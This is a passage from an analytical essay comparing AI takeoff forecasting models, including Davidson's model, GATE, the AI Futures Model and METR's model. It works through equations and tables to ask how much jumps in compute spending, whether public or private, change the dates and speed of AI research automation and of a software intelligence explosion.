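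The reviewer also objects that Davidson treats better algorithms as a fixed multiplier, so ten times the chips always give ten times the effective compute. The reviewer cites scaling results for speech models, in which the transformer's advantage over an older design, the LSTM, grows with scale. In those results, increasing a transformer's compute 10-fold is worth as much as increasing an LSTM's about 15-fold. If the same pattern held over the 12 orders of magnitude between the training runs of 2022 and Davidson's threshold, a fixed multiplier would understate the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers about 150-fold. If future designs have the same property, a state that buys compute gets more for its money than Davidson's model implies.

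The best-guess scenario also leaves out the gains from using more compute after training. A model can often do better by thinking for longer or by producing many answers and choosing the best. Davidson cites an OpenAI experiment in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He estimates that such techniques could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude and bring full automation forward by about five years. The reviewer thinks the default settings should include this effect, capped at about three orders of magnitude.

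This would let a government use its chips either for one giant training run or to run a smaller model for longer on each problem. The saving of one to three orders of magnitude has as large an effect as multiplying the training budget by 10 to 1,000.

The model leaves out some delays that money might not remove. It has no limit on data, and it assumes that organisations use AI as soon as it can do a task and that people whose jobs AI takes over move to other work at once. Davidson adjusts for these omissions by judgement, adding about 30% to the typical length of takeoff. But he also raises the chance of a takeoff under one year by about ten percentage points, mainly because AI might improve in a sudden leap.

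The reviewer doubts Davidson's partial assumption that extra delays and a smaller gap are interchangeable. For software to keep improving faster and faster, the time between finding a better algorithm and using it has to shrink towards zero. A fixed delay of a few months would eventually stop the acceleration, however large the research budget.

### The forecasts since 2023

The reviewer suggested testing the model by starting it in 2012 and comparing its results with the following decade. Spending since publication provides another test, and the model's spending assumptions now look too cautious. In 2022 Davidson put the market for AI chips at about $20 billion a year and cited extrapolations that had it growing 15-fold by 2030. By 2026 four American companies were spending roughly $420 billion a year on AI servers. Their total capital spending rose by 22% between the second and third quarters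 of that year, about as much as Davidson expected world spending on compute to grow in a whole year after wake-up.

The comparison is loose because servers contain more than AI chips and some of the increase came from higher prices. Still, private investment has grown more like the jump that Davidson left out than like his gradual wake-up.

Algorithms also improved much faster than Davidson assumed, and this matters more for the dates. A rough update can start from the training run for Grok 4 in 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year after 2020, that run was worth about 1.2 × 10^29 effective FLOP in Davidson's units. This is 2.9 orders of magnitude below his threshold for the start of takeoff and 6.9 below his threshold for full automation.

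If effective compute grows by 1.04 orders of magnitude a year, as recent rates for compute and algorithms imply, and AI doesn't speed up progress, takeoff starts in 2028 and full automation follows in early 2032. Davidson's factor of 2.5 for automation shortens takeoff from 3.8 years to 1.5, which moves full automation to around the start of 2030. These dates still depend on thresholds that Davidson guessed in 2023. An error of one order of magnitude in the threshold for the start of takeoff would shift it by almost a year.

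## How later models treat compute and investment

In Davidson's model, budgets grow at rates he set in advance. Three later models handle money differently. GATE calculates how much the world should invest, the AI Futures Model divides one leading project's compute among several uses, and METR's model takes a series of compute figures as an input. None of the papers introducing them includes a run with a one-off spending jump, but the equations of GATE and METR's model are simple enough to estimate its effect.

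### GATE: investment as a result

In *GATE*, a planner chooses how much to spend rather than following a fixed rule. Each simulated year, it divides the world's output among consumption, compute, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as factories. It also divides the available compute between training larger models and running existing ones. Because the planner weighs consumption over decades, the amount spent on AI depends partly on how patient households are.

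Investment feeds on itself. Money buys compute, compute trains AI that can do more tasks, those tasks raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more compute. The last steps start weakly, because the tasks that people still do hold back the rest of the economy. Suppose AI labour is unlimited for the automated share of tasks, f, and all displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. With GATE's default settings, and before any growth in ordinary capital, output is then multiplied by

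$$(1-f)^{-1.65}$$

Output would be 1.4 times as large with 20% of tasks automated, 3.1 times as large with 50% and about 45 times as large with 90%. If the share of output spent on AI stayed the same, AI spending would grow by the same factors. This growth could add far more to AI spending than a government programme late in takeoff, but it adds little at the beginning.

According to Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE*, the model's planner may invest more than 10% of world GDP in compute, about 50 times the level when the model was announced, and most of this spending comes before AI produces much of value. With the default settings, AI development immediately takes 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic and advises against reading the model's results as precise predictions.

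Ten percent of GATE's $110 trillion world economy is $11 trillion, while actual AI capital spending in 2026 is close to $1 trillion, so a tenfold jump would only bring actual spending to about the level the planner prefers. This is weak evidence that governments should spend that much, because the planner is assumed to know that AI will eventually be able to do every task and to count all the benefits to society. Investors don't know that AI will be able to do this, and they receive only part of the benefits.

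### What a jump buys in GATE

GATE makes rapid expansion expensive. If x is the number of chips that buyers add per year, as a multiple of the existing stock, the default cost formula is

$$\frac{\text{yearly spending}}{\text{ordinary price of the existing stock}} = \frac{(1+2x)^4-1}{8}$$

When x is small, chips cost their ordinary price. When x is 1, they cost ten times as much on average.

The penalty depends on how fast the chip stock grows rather than its size, so it fades as the stock catches up with a higher budget. The table shows the effect of a lasting tenfold jump in spending. Without the jump, the stock would have doubled every year, even after losing 30% of its chips a year, GATE's default rate.

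| Years after the jump | Stock of chips, GATE's costs | Stock of chips, constant price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 times | 6.7 times |
| 2 | 3.9 times | 8.8 times |
| 3 | 5.4 times | 9.5 times |
| 5 | 7.5 times | 9.9 times |
| In the end | 10 times | 10 times |

With these costs, a sudden jump in spending wastes much of the money in the first years. The planner's fifty-fold increase would at first buy only about three and a half times as many chips.

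The default costs look too steep, though. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Under GATE's formula, growth that fast should have raised chip prices to about 18 times their ordinary level, or three times even with the mildest settings that Epoch AI considers plausible. Prices rose far less than that, probably because chipmakers could take over capacity from other products. The formula may fit better once that capacity runs out.

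GATE also leaves out a limit on very large training runs. Its white paper cites an estimate that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP. The 2 × 10^29 FLOP run in the Apollo-sized national project described earlier falls inside that range. If the limit is near the low end, more money would buy chips that a single run could not use well.

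### Why outside money means something different in GATE

GATE's planner already sets total AI spending at the level that maximises household welfare in the model. If a state programme used part of the same world output, the planner would cut its other AI spending by an equal amount, and M would be 1. A user could force total spending above that level, which would bring automation forward but reduce household welfare.

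State money has a clearer role when something holds investment down. GATE has two optional settings for this:

- The research wedge represents companies' failure to capture all the benefits of their research. By default, the planner sees only an eighth of the true effect of research spending (the range is from a half to a twentieth), so it invests too little. A research subsidy would correspond to a smaller wedge.
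- The uncertainty setting makes the planner unsure whether AI will keep automating tasks or level off before it can do everything. This discourages early investment. A government willing to take the risk could then raise spending by more than it displaced.

GATE applies the wedge to research but not to chip purchases. It therefore supports the case for public research more directly than the case for a public computing programme, but only because Epoch AI built that particular market failure into the model. GATE has no competing companies or countries, so it can't represent a government that spends more because a rival does.

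Epoch AI did not publish a ranking of GATE's inputs with the model, but according to the white paper, the effective compute gap is the main influence on how quickly automation proceeds. At the default values, the gap is nearly six orders of magnitude. The effective compute needed for full automation is even less certain, ranging from 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP. A lasting tenfold jump eventually adds one order of magnitude through chip purchases, which is small compared with the eight orders of magnitude in that range. The jump could still save a useful amount of time wherever the true threshold lies.

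### The AI Futures Model: one project's compute

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) comes from the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario. It follows a single leading AI project through five main milestones:

1. An automated coder can replace the project's entire coding staff.
2. A superhuman AI researcher also matches the best human researcher's "research taste", the skill of choosing and learning from experiments. It makes human AI researchers obsolete.
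3. A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the project's best researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the median one.
4. A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
5. A superintelligence exceeds the best humans at those tasks by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

The model divides the project's compute in fixed proportions among training, experiments and running automated coders, so more money for compute increases all three. Human labour is a separate input. Ten times the training compute gives ten times the effective compute, but with the default settings, ten times the experiment compute speeds up experiments by at most 4.5 times. The actual gain is smaller because experiments also need people or AI systems to write the code.

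GATE models the whole world's spending, but here only the leading project's compute counts, so merging companies' chips would register as a large jump.

### Slower growth in compute

The group expects growth in compute and staff to slow as chip production, investment, recruitment and energy run into limits. METR describes a series that approximates the AI Futures Model's compute after 2030. In this series, compute doubles each year at first, but annual growth slows gradually to a factor of 1.25 by 2058. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 years at the initial rate and more than ten years at the 2058 rate.

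One published comparison gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The AI Futures Project's earlier model forecast a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder, for January 2027. With median settings, its new model forecasts it for December 2031. The group divides the five-year difference as follows.

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before it can do all coding | 2 years |
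| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute added as an input | 1 year |
| Other new parameter values | 1 year |

The second row is the closest to a published run with slower compute growth, but it combines compute with staff. The third row also matters because when software progress depends on experiments as well as people, a shortage of compute can delay it and extra compute can speed it up.

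In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project noted that compute and labour grow more slowly in the model's later years, which spreads the later forecast dates over more years. A spending jump would also save more time once growth had slowed.

### The trend that moves the date by two decades

The original version of the model sets the effective compute needed for an automated coder by extrapolating METR's time horizon, the length of coding task that AI can complete. The automated-coder date depends most on one parameter, which has little to do with money and determines whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the one before. METR reports that changing this parameter could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

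Suppose, for example, that AI is ten doublings away from the required horizon and the next doubling takes five months.

| Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 33 months |
| The same | 50 months |
| 10% longer | 80 months |

A change of 10% per doubling has little effect at first but adds up. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 50 months. In the model, an infinite horizon roughly corresponds to AI that can outperform people at coding tasks of any length. Past data can't settle whether doublings are getting shorter, because such small changes are hard to detect over a few years.

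Less extreme changes also have large effects. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, found that replacing his accelerating trend with a steady exponential delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months seen in more recent models, the steady trend put the automated coder in 2030.

New data moved the forecasts again within months. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had lowered their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, and Kokotajlo had also reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. They did not cite a change in compute as a reason.

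The group has since reduced its reliance on time horizons. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) adds two other ways to set the threshold, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The three methods gave similar dates, although the same people chose the settings for each.

In a simple version of the uplift method, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

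Spending doesn't appear in this calculation because the trend already includes the growth in compute and research that produced it. Extra spending would change the forecast only if it pushed progress ahead of the trend. If a tenfold jump in spending added ten months of ordinary progress, it would provide two of the 4.2 doublings. But a government starting now would have little time to buy and install chips and train a model before the forecast date.

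### What the 2026 updates changed about compute

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began explicitly simulating the leading AI's training run in its takeoff model. A better algorithm now helps only after it has been used in training, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The change came from the group's work on Plan A, its proposal for managing AI development, and lets the group estimate the effects of policies that restrict compute.

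The compute and labour series had not changed since December 2025, and one of the three forecasters wrote that he had since come to expect more capital spending. The model's forecasts therefore leave out at least part of the 2026 surge in private spending, though they include that year's evidence about coding. They also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown.

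Neither the original presentation nor the 2026 updates give a separate figure for compute's effect on the length of takeoff, but some indirect evidence suggests that it matters. In the December 2025 version, takeoff from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence takes only months in some simulations, while in others progress stalls until the project gets more compute. The group says that including growth in compute made very slow takeoffs less likely than in its earlier model. A jump in spending could therefore shorten a stalled takeoff considerably but make little difference to one that was already fast.

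### METR's simpler model

METR built its model partly because it considered the AI Futures Model too sensitive to the time-horizon trend. It took about 15 hours to create and write up, and METR describes its parameter values as educated guesses. Its main equations are

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}$$

$$f = \frac{1}{1 + \left(E_{50}/CS\right)^{v}}$$

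Here S is algorithmic efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute and f is the automated share of AI research. Effective compute is C times S, and E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the research. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and compute, respectively, speed up research. β determines how quickly further improvements get harder, and v determines how quickly automation rises with effective compute.

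People work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI has taken over 90% of tasks, ten times as many people can work on each remaining task, so the first equation divides L by 1 − f. AI never slows down the tasks it has automated.

Compute speeds up research in the first equation and directly raises effective compute in the second. METR gives these values and ranges for the model's eight inputs.

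| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency, January 2026 | fivefold a year |
| Share of AI research automated, January 2026 | 25–50% |
| Slowness of automation (1/v) | 1.5–4.2 |
| Diminishing returns to software research (β) | 0.3–1 |
| Returns to labour and compute together (α + ζ) | 0.8–1 |
| Labour's part of those returns | 12–35% |
| Human labour | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
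| Compute | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |

In METR's model, the median date for 99% automation of AI research is in the second half of 2032. METR considers several of the model's assumptions deliberately cautious: time horizons don't accelerate on their own, AI never automates every task, and plentiful AI labour can't make up for a shortage of people on the remaining tasks.

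METR's sensitivity analysis holds one parameter at a chosen value and draws the rest at random. Diminishing returns (β) and a slow response of automation to effective compute (1/v) delay 99% automation the most, while the other parameters have modest effects. If β is 0.9, close to the top of its range, the median date moves to 2034. A slow response can push it to 2036, but only if 1/v is above 3.6. At that value, AI needs 37 times as much effective compute to go from automating half of research tasks to automating 73%.

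How returns are divided between labour and compute matters little, because both inputs grow quickly. Automation multiplies the effective number of people working on each remaining task, and compute rises every year. If one input mattered less, the other would make up much of the difference. METR also finds that growth in compute contributes more to research output than growth in labour.

### A jump in METR's model

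METR did not publish results for other compute series, but the equations are easy to solve for a different one. With every parameter in the middle of its range, they give 99% automation in early 2033, slightly later than the published median. The table varies only the compute series.

| Compute from January 2027 | 99% automation | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| METR's series | early 2033 | none |
| 1.33 times METR's series | autumn 2032 | 5 months |
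| 2 times METR's series | early 2032 | 1 year |
| 10 times METR's series | early 2030 | 3 years |
| No slowdown in growth after 2029 | early 2032 | 11 months |

A lasting tenfold jump saves far more time here than the ten months it would save if it raised only training compute. By 2030, the extra experiments have made algorithms about 17 times as efficient as they would have been without the jump, so effective compute is more than 100 times as large. Growth has also slowed by the early 2030s, so skipping some of it saves more time.

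The gain is probably too large. Right after the jump, algorithms improve more than five times as fast, even though the project has hired nobody. METR's equation allows this because compute can replace labour without limit. In the AI Futures Model, compute and labour are slight complements, so extra compute helps less when there are too few people or AI systems to use it. METR defends its choice by noting that the ratio of compute to labour changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period it studies. That defence is weaker for a sudden tenfold jump, which adds another factor of ten before laboratories can adapt.

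The table also assumes that the whole increase is running on the first day of 2027. Shortages of memory and packaging would delay much of it, and higher prices would reduce it.

The jump changes the speed of takeoff as well as the date. In the mid-range calculation, AI can do half of AI research by the summer of 2026, before the extra compute arrives. With the jump, going from 50% to 99% takes 3.5 years instead of 6.5. METR, however, regards its model as a tool for estimating dates, not the speed of takeoff.

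### Why a low ranking can mislead

For a small change in an input, the effect on the date is roughly

$$\text{change in date} \approx \text{effect per unit of the input} \times \text{range tried}$$

A parameter can rank low because it has little effect, because the modeller tried only a narrow range, or both. METR did not vary its assumptions about compute, so compute could not have ranked among the strongest inputs, however large its effect.

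If METR had let compute from 2027 onwards vary from about a third of its assumed level to three times that level, the date in the mid-range calculation would have moved by about three years across that range. Compute would then have ranked close to diminishing returns and the slowness of automation in its effect on the date.

Wide ranges cause the opposite problem. The time-horizon parameter shifts the arrival of the automated coder by two decades, partly because nobody knows its value. That makes it the best parameter for forecasters to research, but a government can't change it by spending money. Spending can matter a great deal for policy even when it contributes little to a forecast's uncertainty. Davidson's gradual investment rates raise the same difficulty.

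| | *GATE* | AI Futures Project | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of spending | The planner chooses it | One project's compute and staff, on assumed paths | Compute and labour series supplied by the user |
| Effect on date | No jump published; M is 1 if the planner offsets state money | About 1 year later with slower compute and staff growth; no separate figure for compute | No variation published; the equations give about 3 years earlier for a tenfold jump |
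| Effect on duration | No jump published | No separate figure; some takeoffs stall until compute grows | No variation published; from 50% to 99%, 3.5 years instead of 6.5 with a tenfold jump |
| Strongest parameter | Effective compute gap, for the speed of automation; no ranking published | Time-horizon trend, for the automated coder in the original version | Diminishing returns and the slowness of automation |

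The three models' results measure different things, so their differences are little evidence of which model is right. GATE's planner can cancel out a government's contribution. In METR's equation, every extra chip speeds up research, whether or not anyone is available to use it. An estimate for a real programme would need to include companies' likely response, as models like GATE do, and the effect of experiments, as models like METR's do. The model of compute slowdowns by Whitfill and colleagues also includes the effect of experiments.

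## When AI does the research: does money still matter?

Once AI can do all the cognitive work of AI research, a laboratory can use extra compute to run more AI researchers. More money then affects the speed of progress more than the dates when milestones arrive. In the simplest model, ten times the compute shortens a 12-month takeoff to about four months, so it ends only about eight months earlier. The extra chips also have to be running before the takeoff is over, which is unlikely if a government orders them only when AI takes over the research.

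### The feedback model

After full automation, research input is the amount of work that AI researchers do. It is proportional to compute, C, times algorithmic efficiency, S, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. The stock of past research, K, and the efficiency it produces follow

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = (C S)^{\lambda}, \qquad S = K^{r}$$

Combining the two gives the growth rate of software:

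$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = r\,C^{\lambda}\,S^{\lambda - 1/r}$$

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reaches the same equation in different symbols.

When S doubles, there are twice as many AI researchers, so research goes 2^λ times as fast. But new ideas also get harder to find, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research. Each doubling therefore lasts 2^(1/r − λ) times as long as the one before. Doublings get shorter, and progress accelerates without any added chips, if the return to research, rλ, is above 1; they get longer if it is below 1. With λ at 0.5, a return of 1.2 makes each doubling 6% shorter than the last, and a return of 0.8 makes each one 9% longer.

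Multiplying compute by M multiplies the growth rate by M^λ at every level of S. The time needed to reach any given level of software is therefore divided by M^λ. This holds whatever the return is, as long as compute stays fixed after the jump. With λ at 0.5:

| Jump in compute | A 12-month climb takes | A 3-month climb takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.33 times | 10.4 months | 2.6 months |
| 2 times | 8.5 months | 2.1 months |
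| 10 times | 3.8 months | 4 weeks |
| 100 times | 1.2 months | 9 days |

If λ is only 0.2, near the low end of the published estimates, a tenfold jump shortens the 12-month climb to 7.6 months.

Suppose that AI research becomes fully automated in January 2030 and that software then takes a year to improve a thousandfold. With ten times the compute, the same improvement would be complete in late April 2030 instead of January 2031. That eight-month difference is small compared with the years of uncertainty in the forecast's dates, but it matters a great deal to a government or safety team that has to react to each new system, because they would have under four months to do what they might otherwise have done in twelve.

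### If the return is below 1

With a return below 1 and fixed compute, software keeps improving but ever more slowly. Steady growth then requires growing compute, and in the long run

$$g_S = \frac{r\lambda}{1 - r\lambda}\,g_C$$

where g_C is the growth rate of compute. If the return is 0.5, software grows exactly as fast as compute does.

Feedback now amplifies spending. A jump by M eventually raises S by M^(rλ) through the extra research it pays for. The better algorithms in turn run more researchers, who raise S by a further M^((rλ)²), and so on. The exponents, including 1 for the chips themselves, add up to a geometric series, so effective compute eventually rises by a factor of

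$$M^{1 + r\lambda + (r\lambda)^2 + \dots} = M^{1/(1 - r\lambda)}$$

With a return of 0.5, ten times the compute eventually gives a hundred times the effective compute. Getting most of the way there takes a few years. The figures below assume that λ is 0.5 and that compute would have grown fivefold a year without the jump.

| Time after a tenfold jump | Effective compute, compared with no jump |
|---|---|
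| At once | 10 times |
| 6 months | 29 times |
| 1 year | 48 times |
| 2 years | 75 times |
| In the end | 100 times |

The feedback that produces the hundredfold gain also amplifies ordinary growth. In this example effective compute grows 25-fold a year even without the jump, so a factor of 100 saves 17 months, as the model by Whitfill and colleagues also implies. With any return below 1, the time saved in the end depends only on M and on how fast compute was already growing. If compute were growing 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold jump would eventually save two and a half years.

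If the return is below 1, money therefore still matters for dates after full automation. A lasting jump in spending saves at least as much time as it did before automation.

### Chips that arrive too late

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) contrasts software and hardware feedback. Developers can use improved software for research almost immediately, but better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. A large data centre takes about two years to build and a chip factory two to five, so a year-long surge in software progress would end before either was ready.

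Suppose a tenfold increase in compute takes 24 months from approval to operation, the climb would last 12 months without it, and λ is 0.5. The extra compute shortens only the part of the climb that remains when the chips start running.

| Approval, before full automation | Chips start running | The climb takes |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | on the day of full automation | 3.8 months |
| 18 months | 6 months into the climb | 7.9 months |
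| 15 months | 9 months into the climb | 9.9 months |
| 12 months or less | after the climb | 12 months |

A government that waits for proof that AI can do the research would fall into the last row.

Spending much earlier has a different effect, because it also brings full automation forward. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold. A lasting tenfold jump in compute several years before full automation then brings it forward by almost ten months. Compute would have grown 3.7-fold in that time, so the laboratory reaches full automation with only 2.7 times the compute it would otherwise have had at that point, and with less efficient algorithms. The time needed to go from one fixed level of effective compute to another is proportional to C^(−1/r), where C is compute. With λ at 0.5 and a return of 1.2, progress that would have taken 12 months after full automation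 takes about eight. The laboratory therefore reaches the higher level about 14 months sooner, and ten of those months come from automating earlier.

Early money thus moves the dates more, and compute that arrives just in time for full automation does more to the speed.

Existing compute avoids these delays. At the end of 2025, the five leading laboratories together had 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. With λ at 0.5, pooling it for automated research would make software improve 1.9 times as fast and shorten a 12-month climb to 6.4 months. Taking over all the AI chips in the US, 6.6 times OpenAI's total, would shorten it to 4.7 months. Pooling chips for automated research may be easier than pooling them for one training run, because separate AI researchers need to exchange data less often than the parts of a training run do.

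Companies can also shift compute on their own. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 OpenAI report that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If a company uses half its compute to serve customers and moves that half to research, a 12-month climb shrinks to 8.5 months, though the company gives up its revenue in the meantime.

Chips already on order also matter. If the world's stock of chips keeps tripling every year, deliveries over the next six months will equal about 73% of the stock now installed. A state with first claim on those deliveries, and on the data centers meant to house them, could give one project a large increase in computing power during the takeoff.

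New construction can affect a slower takeoff more because more of it is finished in time. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. Spending on laboratories and factories acts through the last two. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a loop in which higher economic output funds more research. In its simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to explosive growth within six years. Data centres approved at the start of that period would be running for most of it.

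### Estimates of the return

Progress on fixed compute accelerates when the return is above 1, and the evidence suggests that the return is close to 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, collect estimates from several fields. Their r corresponds to rλ here.

| Field | Central estimate |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints) | 1.1 |
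| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Programs that test whether logical formulas can be true | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The first five rows come from Epoch AI. Eth and Davidson trust the computer vision estimate most, and even its range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. The last row is their own rough estimate, which divides a 28% yearly improvement in algorithms by 7% growth in computer-science employment and degrees. They advise being especially cautious with it.

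These figures mostly leave out improvements made after training and gains that give AI new capabilities. Each might double the return, so Eth and Davidson put it at 1 to 4. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had growing amounts of compute, which AI researchers on fixed hardware would lack. They give a 30–60% probability that software progress would accelerate on fixed hardware if people did nothing to stop it.

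Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* makes similar corrections one at a time.

| Step | Return after it |
|---|---|
| Computer vision, as measured | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve AI after training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no new scale of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
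| Ideas get harder to find by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The steps nearly cancel out, and each is partly a guess. If the first correction were 1.5 instead of 2 and the other steps stayed the same, the result would be about 0.8, and progress would slow down instead of speeding up.

Two of the cuts, from 4 to 3 and from 3 to 1.7, apply only because the scenario holds compute fixed. A programme that kept compute growing quickly through takeoff would shrink both cuts. Spending might therefore help determine whether progress accelerates at all. The M^λ rule omits this effect because it takes the return as given.

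Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is today, while people still do much of the research. They measure AI on Epoch AI's capabilities index, where one point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. With a return of 1, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive after the index had risen 16 points, which is about 9% per point. The team thinks 9% is probably too high, but expects the figure to keep rising as AI takes on more of the work.

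Progress could still be fast at first if the return were just below 1. In an example from Eth and Davidson, the return is 0.7 and software doubles in the first month after full automation. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but AI improves about 30-fold in the first year. They consider that roughly comparable to today's pace, which includes gains from growing compute.

### Simulations on fixed compute

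Davidson and Houlden start their simulations when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays constant from then on. They draw four numbers at random for each run:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speedup of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Return to research | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
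| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from parallel work (an exponent, like λ) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The copies do 900 times as much thinking as the staff they replace, but the median speedup is only eightfold, partly because experiments still need compute. Surveys of researchers suggested speedups of 10 to 28 times, and the model's equation gives 15, but Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure to be cautious. They note that earlier AI systems may already have found the easy improvements.

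The results are in years of AI progress at the recent pace, when effective compute grew about tenfold a year. Half of that growth came from software, so three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements.

| Progress | Compute fixed | Gradual start, compute growing |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years within 1 year | 57% | 59% |
| At least 3 years within 4 months | 41% | 48% |
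| At least 10 years within 1 year | 18% | 32% |
| At least 10 years within 4 months | 12% | 24% |

The right-hand column comes from a variant that begins before full automation. Compute grows about 4,000-fold over five years and then stops, while AI's contribution to research rises step by step. The variant also uses a higher return (a median of 1.7) and puts the limits of software three years further away, so the difference between the columns does not isolate the effect of more compute. Davidson and Houlden suspect that these changes explain the more dramatic results.

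Neither column includes a spending jump, but the equations can. In their median case λ is 0.6, so ten times the compute for both running AI and experiments makes software improve four times as fast. If only one of the two uses got the extra chips, it would improve twice as fast. With every input at its median, and a limit 88 doublings of software away (11 years at recent rates), the equations give:

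| | No jump | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for software to deliver 3 years of AI progress | 7 months | under 2 months |
| AI progress from software in the first year | 4.4 years | 6.7 years |

The jump makes software progress four times as fast but adds only half as much again to the first year's total, because software gets closer to its limits and each further improvement is harder. (The extra compute itself adds about one more year of progress.)

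In this median case, software progress speeds up by only about a third over the first four or five months, then slows. Most of the speed comes from the eightfold boost at the start. In a typical run, the laboratory's compute on the first day therefore matters more than whether the return starts slightly above or slightly below 1.

### The limits of software

No algorithm can make a pocket calculator perform like a top expert, so the return must eventually fall to zero. Davidson and Houlden assume that it falls by the same amount each time software doubles. If the return starts above 1 in a run, it therefore drops below 1 by the end.

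They start their estimate of the distance from the human brain. They suppose that a person's learning up to the age of 30 takes perhaps 10^24 FLOP, and that training the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10^28. Matching the brain's efficiency would then be an improvement of four orders of magnitude, or two to six allowing for uncertainty. They add another four to ten for ways in which AI could learn better than people do. The largest of these comes from the brain seeing very little data for its size. If it followed the same scaling rules as language models, training with a better balance of size and data could save four or five orders of magnitude. Other gains might come from more relevant data, better learning algorithms and closer coordination between copies.

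Eth and Davidson add that human ability is unlikely to be near the limit, since people vary widely in ability and evolution only recently produced a species able to do science. But nobody has measured most of these factors. In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of its two authors accepted that the uncertainty is far wider than the simulations allow, and that very dramatic outcomes deserve more weight.

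Near the limits, money again matters for how far AI can go. As the return falls towards zero, M^(1/(1 − rλ)) falls towards M. At zero, ten times the compute gives ten times the effective compute, and only more compute can raise it further. If the limits are close, the period of software progress could be short, and later progress would depend on chip factories and power stations.

### Can the loop keep getting faster?

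With a return above 1, S reaches infinity on a definite date in the equation. Ord shows that this depends on treating improvement as continuous. In practice, feedback comes in rounds, in which AI finds an improvement, someone trains or modifies a system, and the new system starts work. If a round has a minimum length, only a finite number of rounds fit before any date, so growth can still be faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects literally infinite growth, so the practical disagreement is about how short a round can get.

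Eth and Davidson answer that AI could use some of its efficiency gains to train faster. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a developer could finish training in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months, or into eight months if each takes 75% as long. Davidson has estimated that retraining would make the path to superhuman AI one to three times as long. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulations, the probabilities hardly changed.

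Their answer works for a while, but training time cannot shrink forever, and extra chips help less as it gets shorter. More chips can run more experiments in parallel, but each step of a calculation still has to wait for the steps it depends on.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects to a constant λ because it implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell argues that the tools for dividing up, coordinating and recombining work limit how many researchers can usefully work together at any moment. For example, adding engineers to a robot factory will not double its productivity in ten minutes, however many are added.

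What happens after full automation then depends on how fast those tools improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the supply of AI research, the usual model holds.
- If they lag behind that supply but outpace technology in general, growth still explodes, only later.
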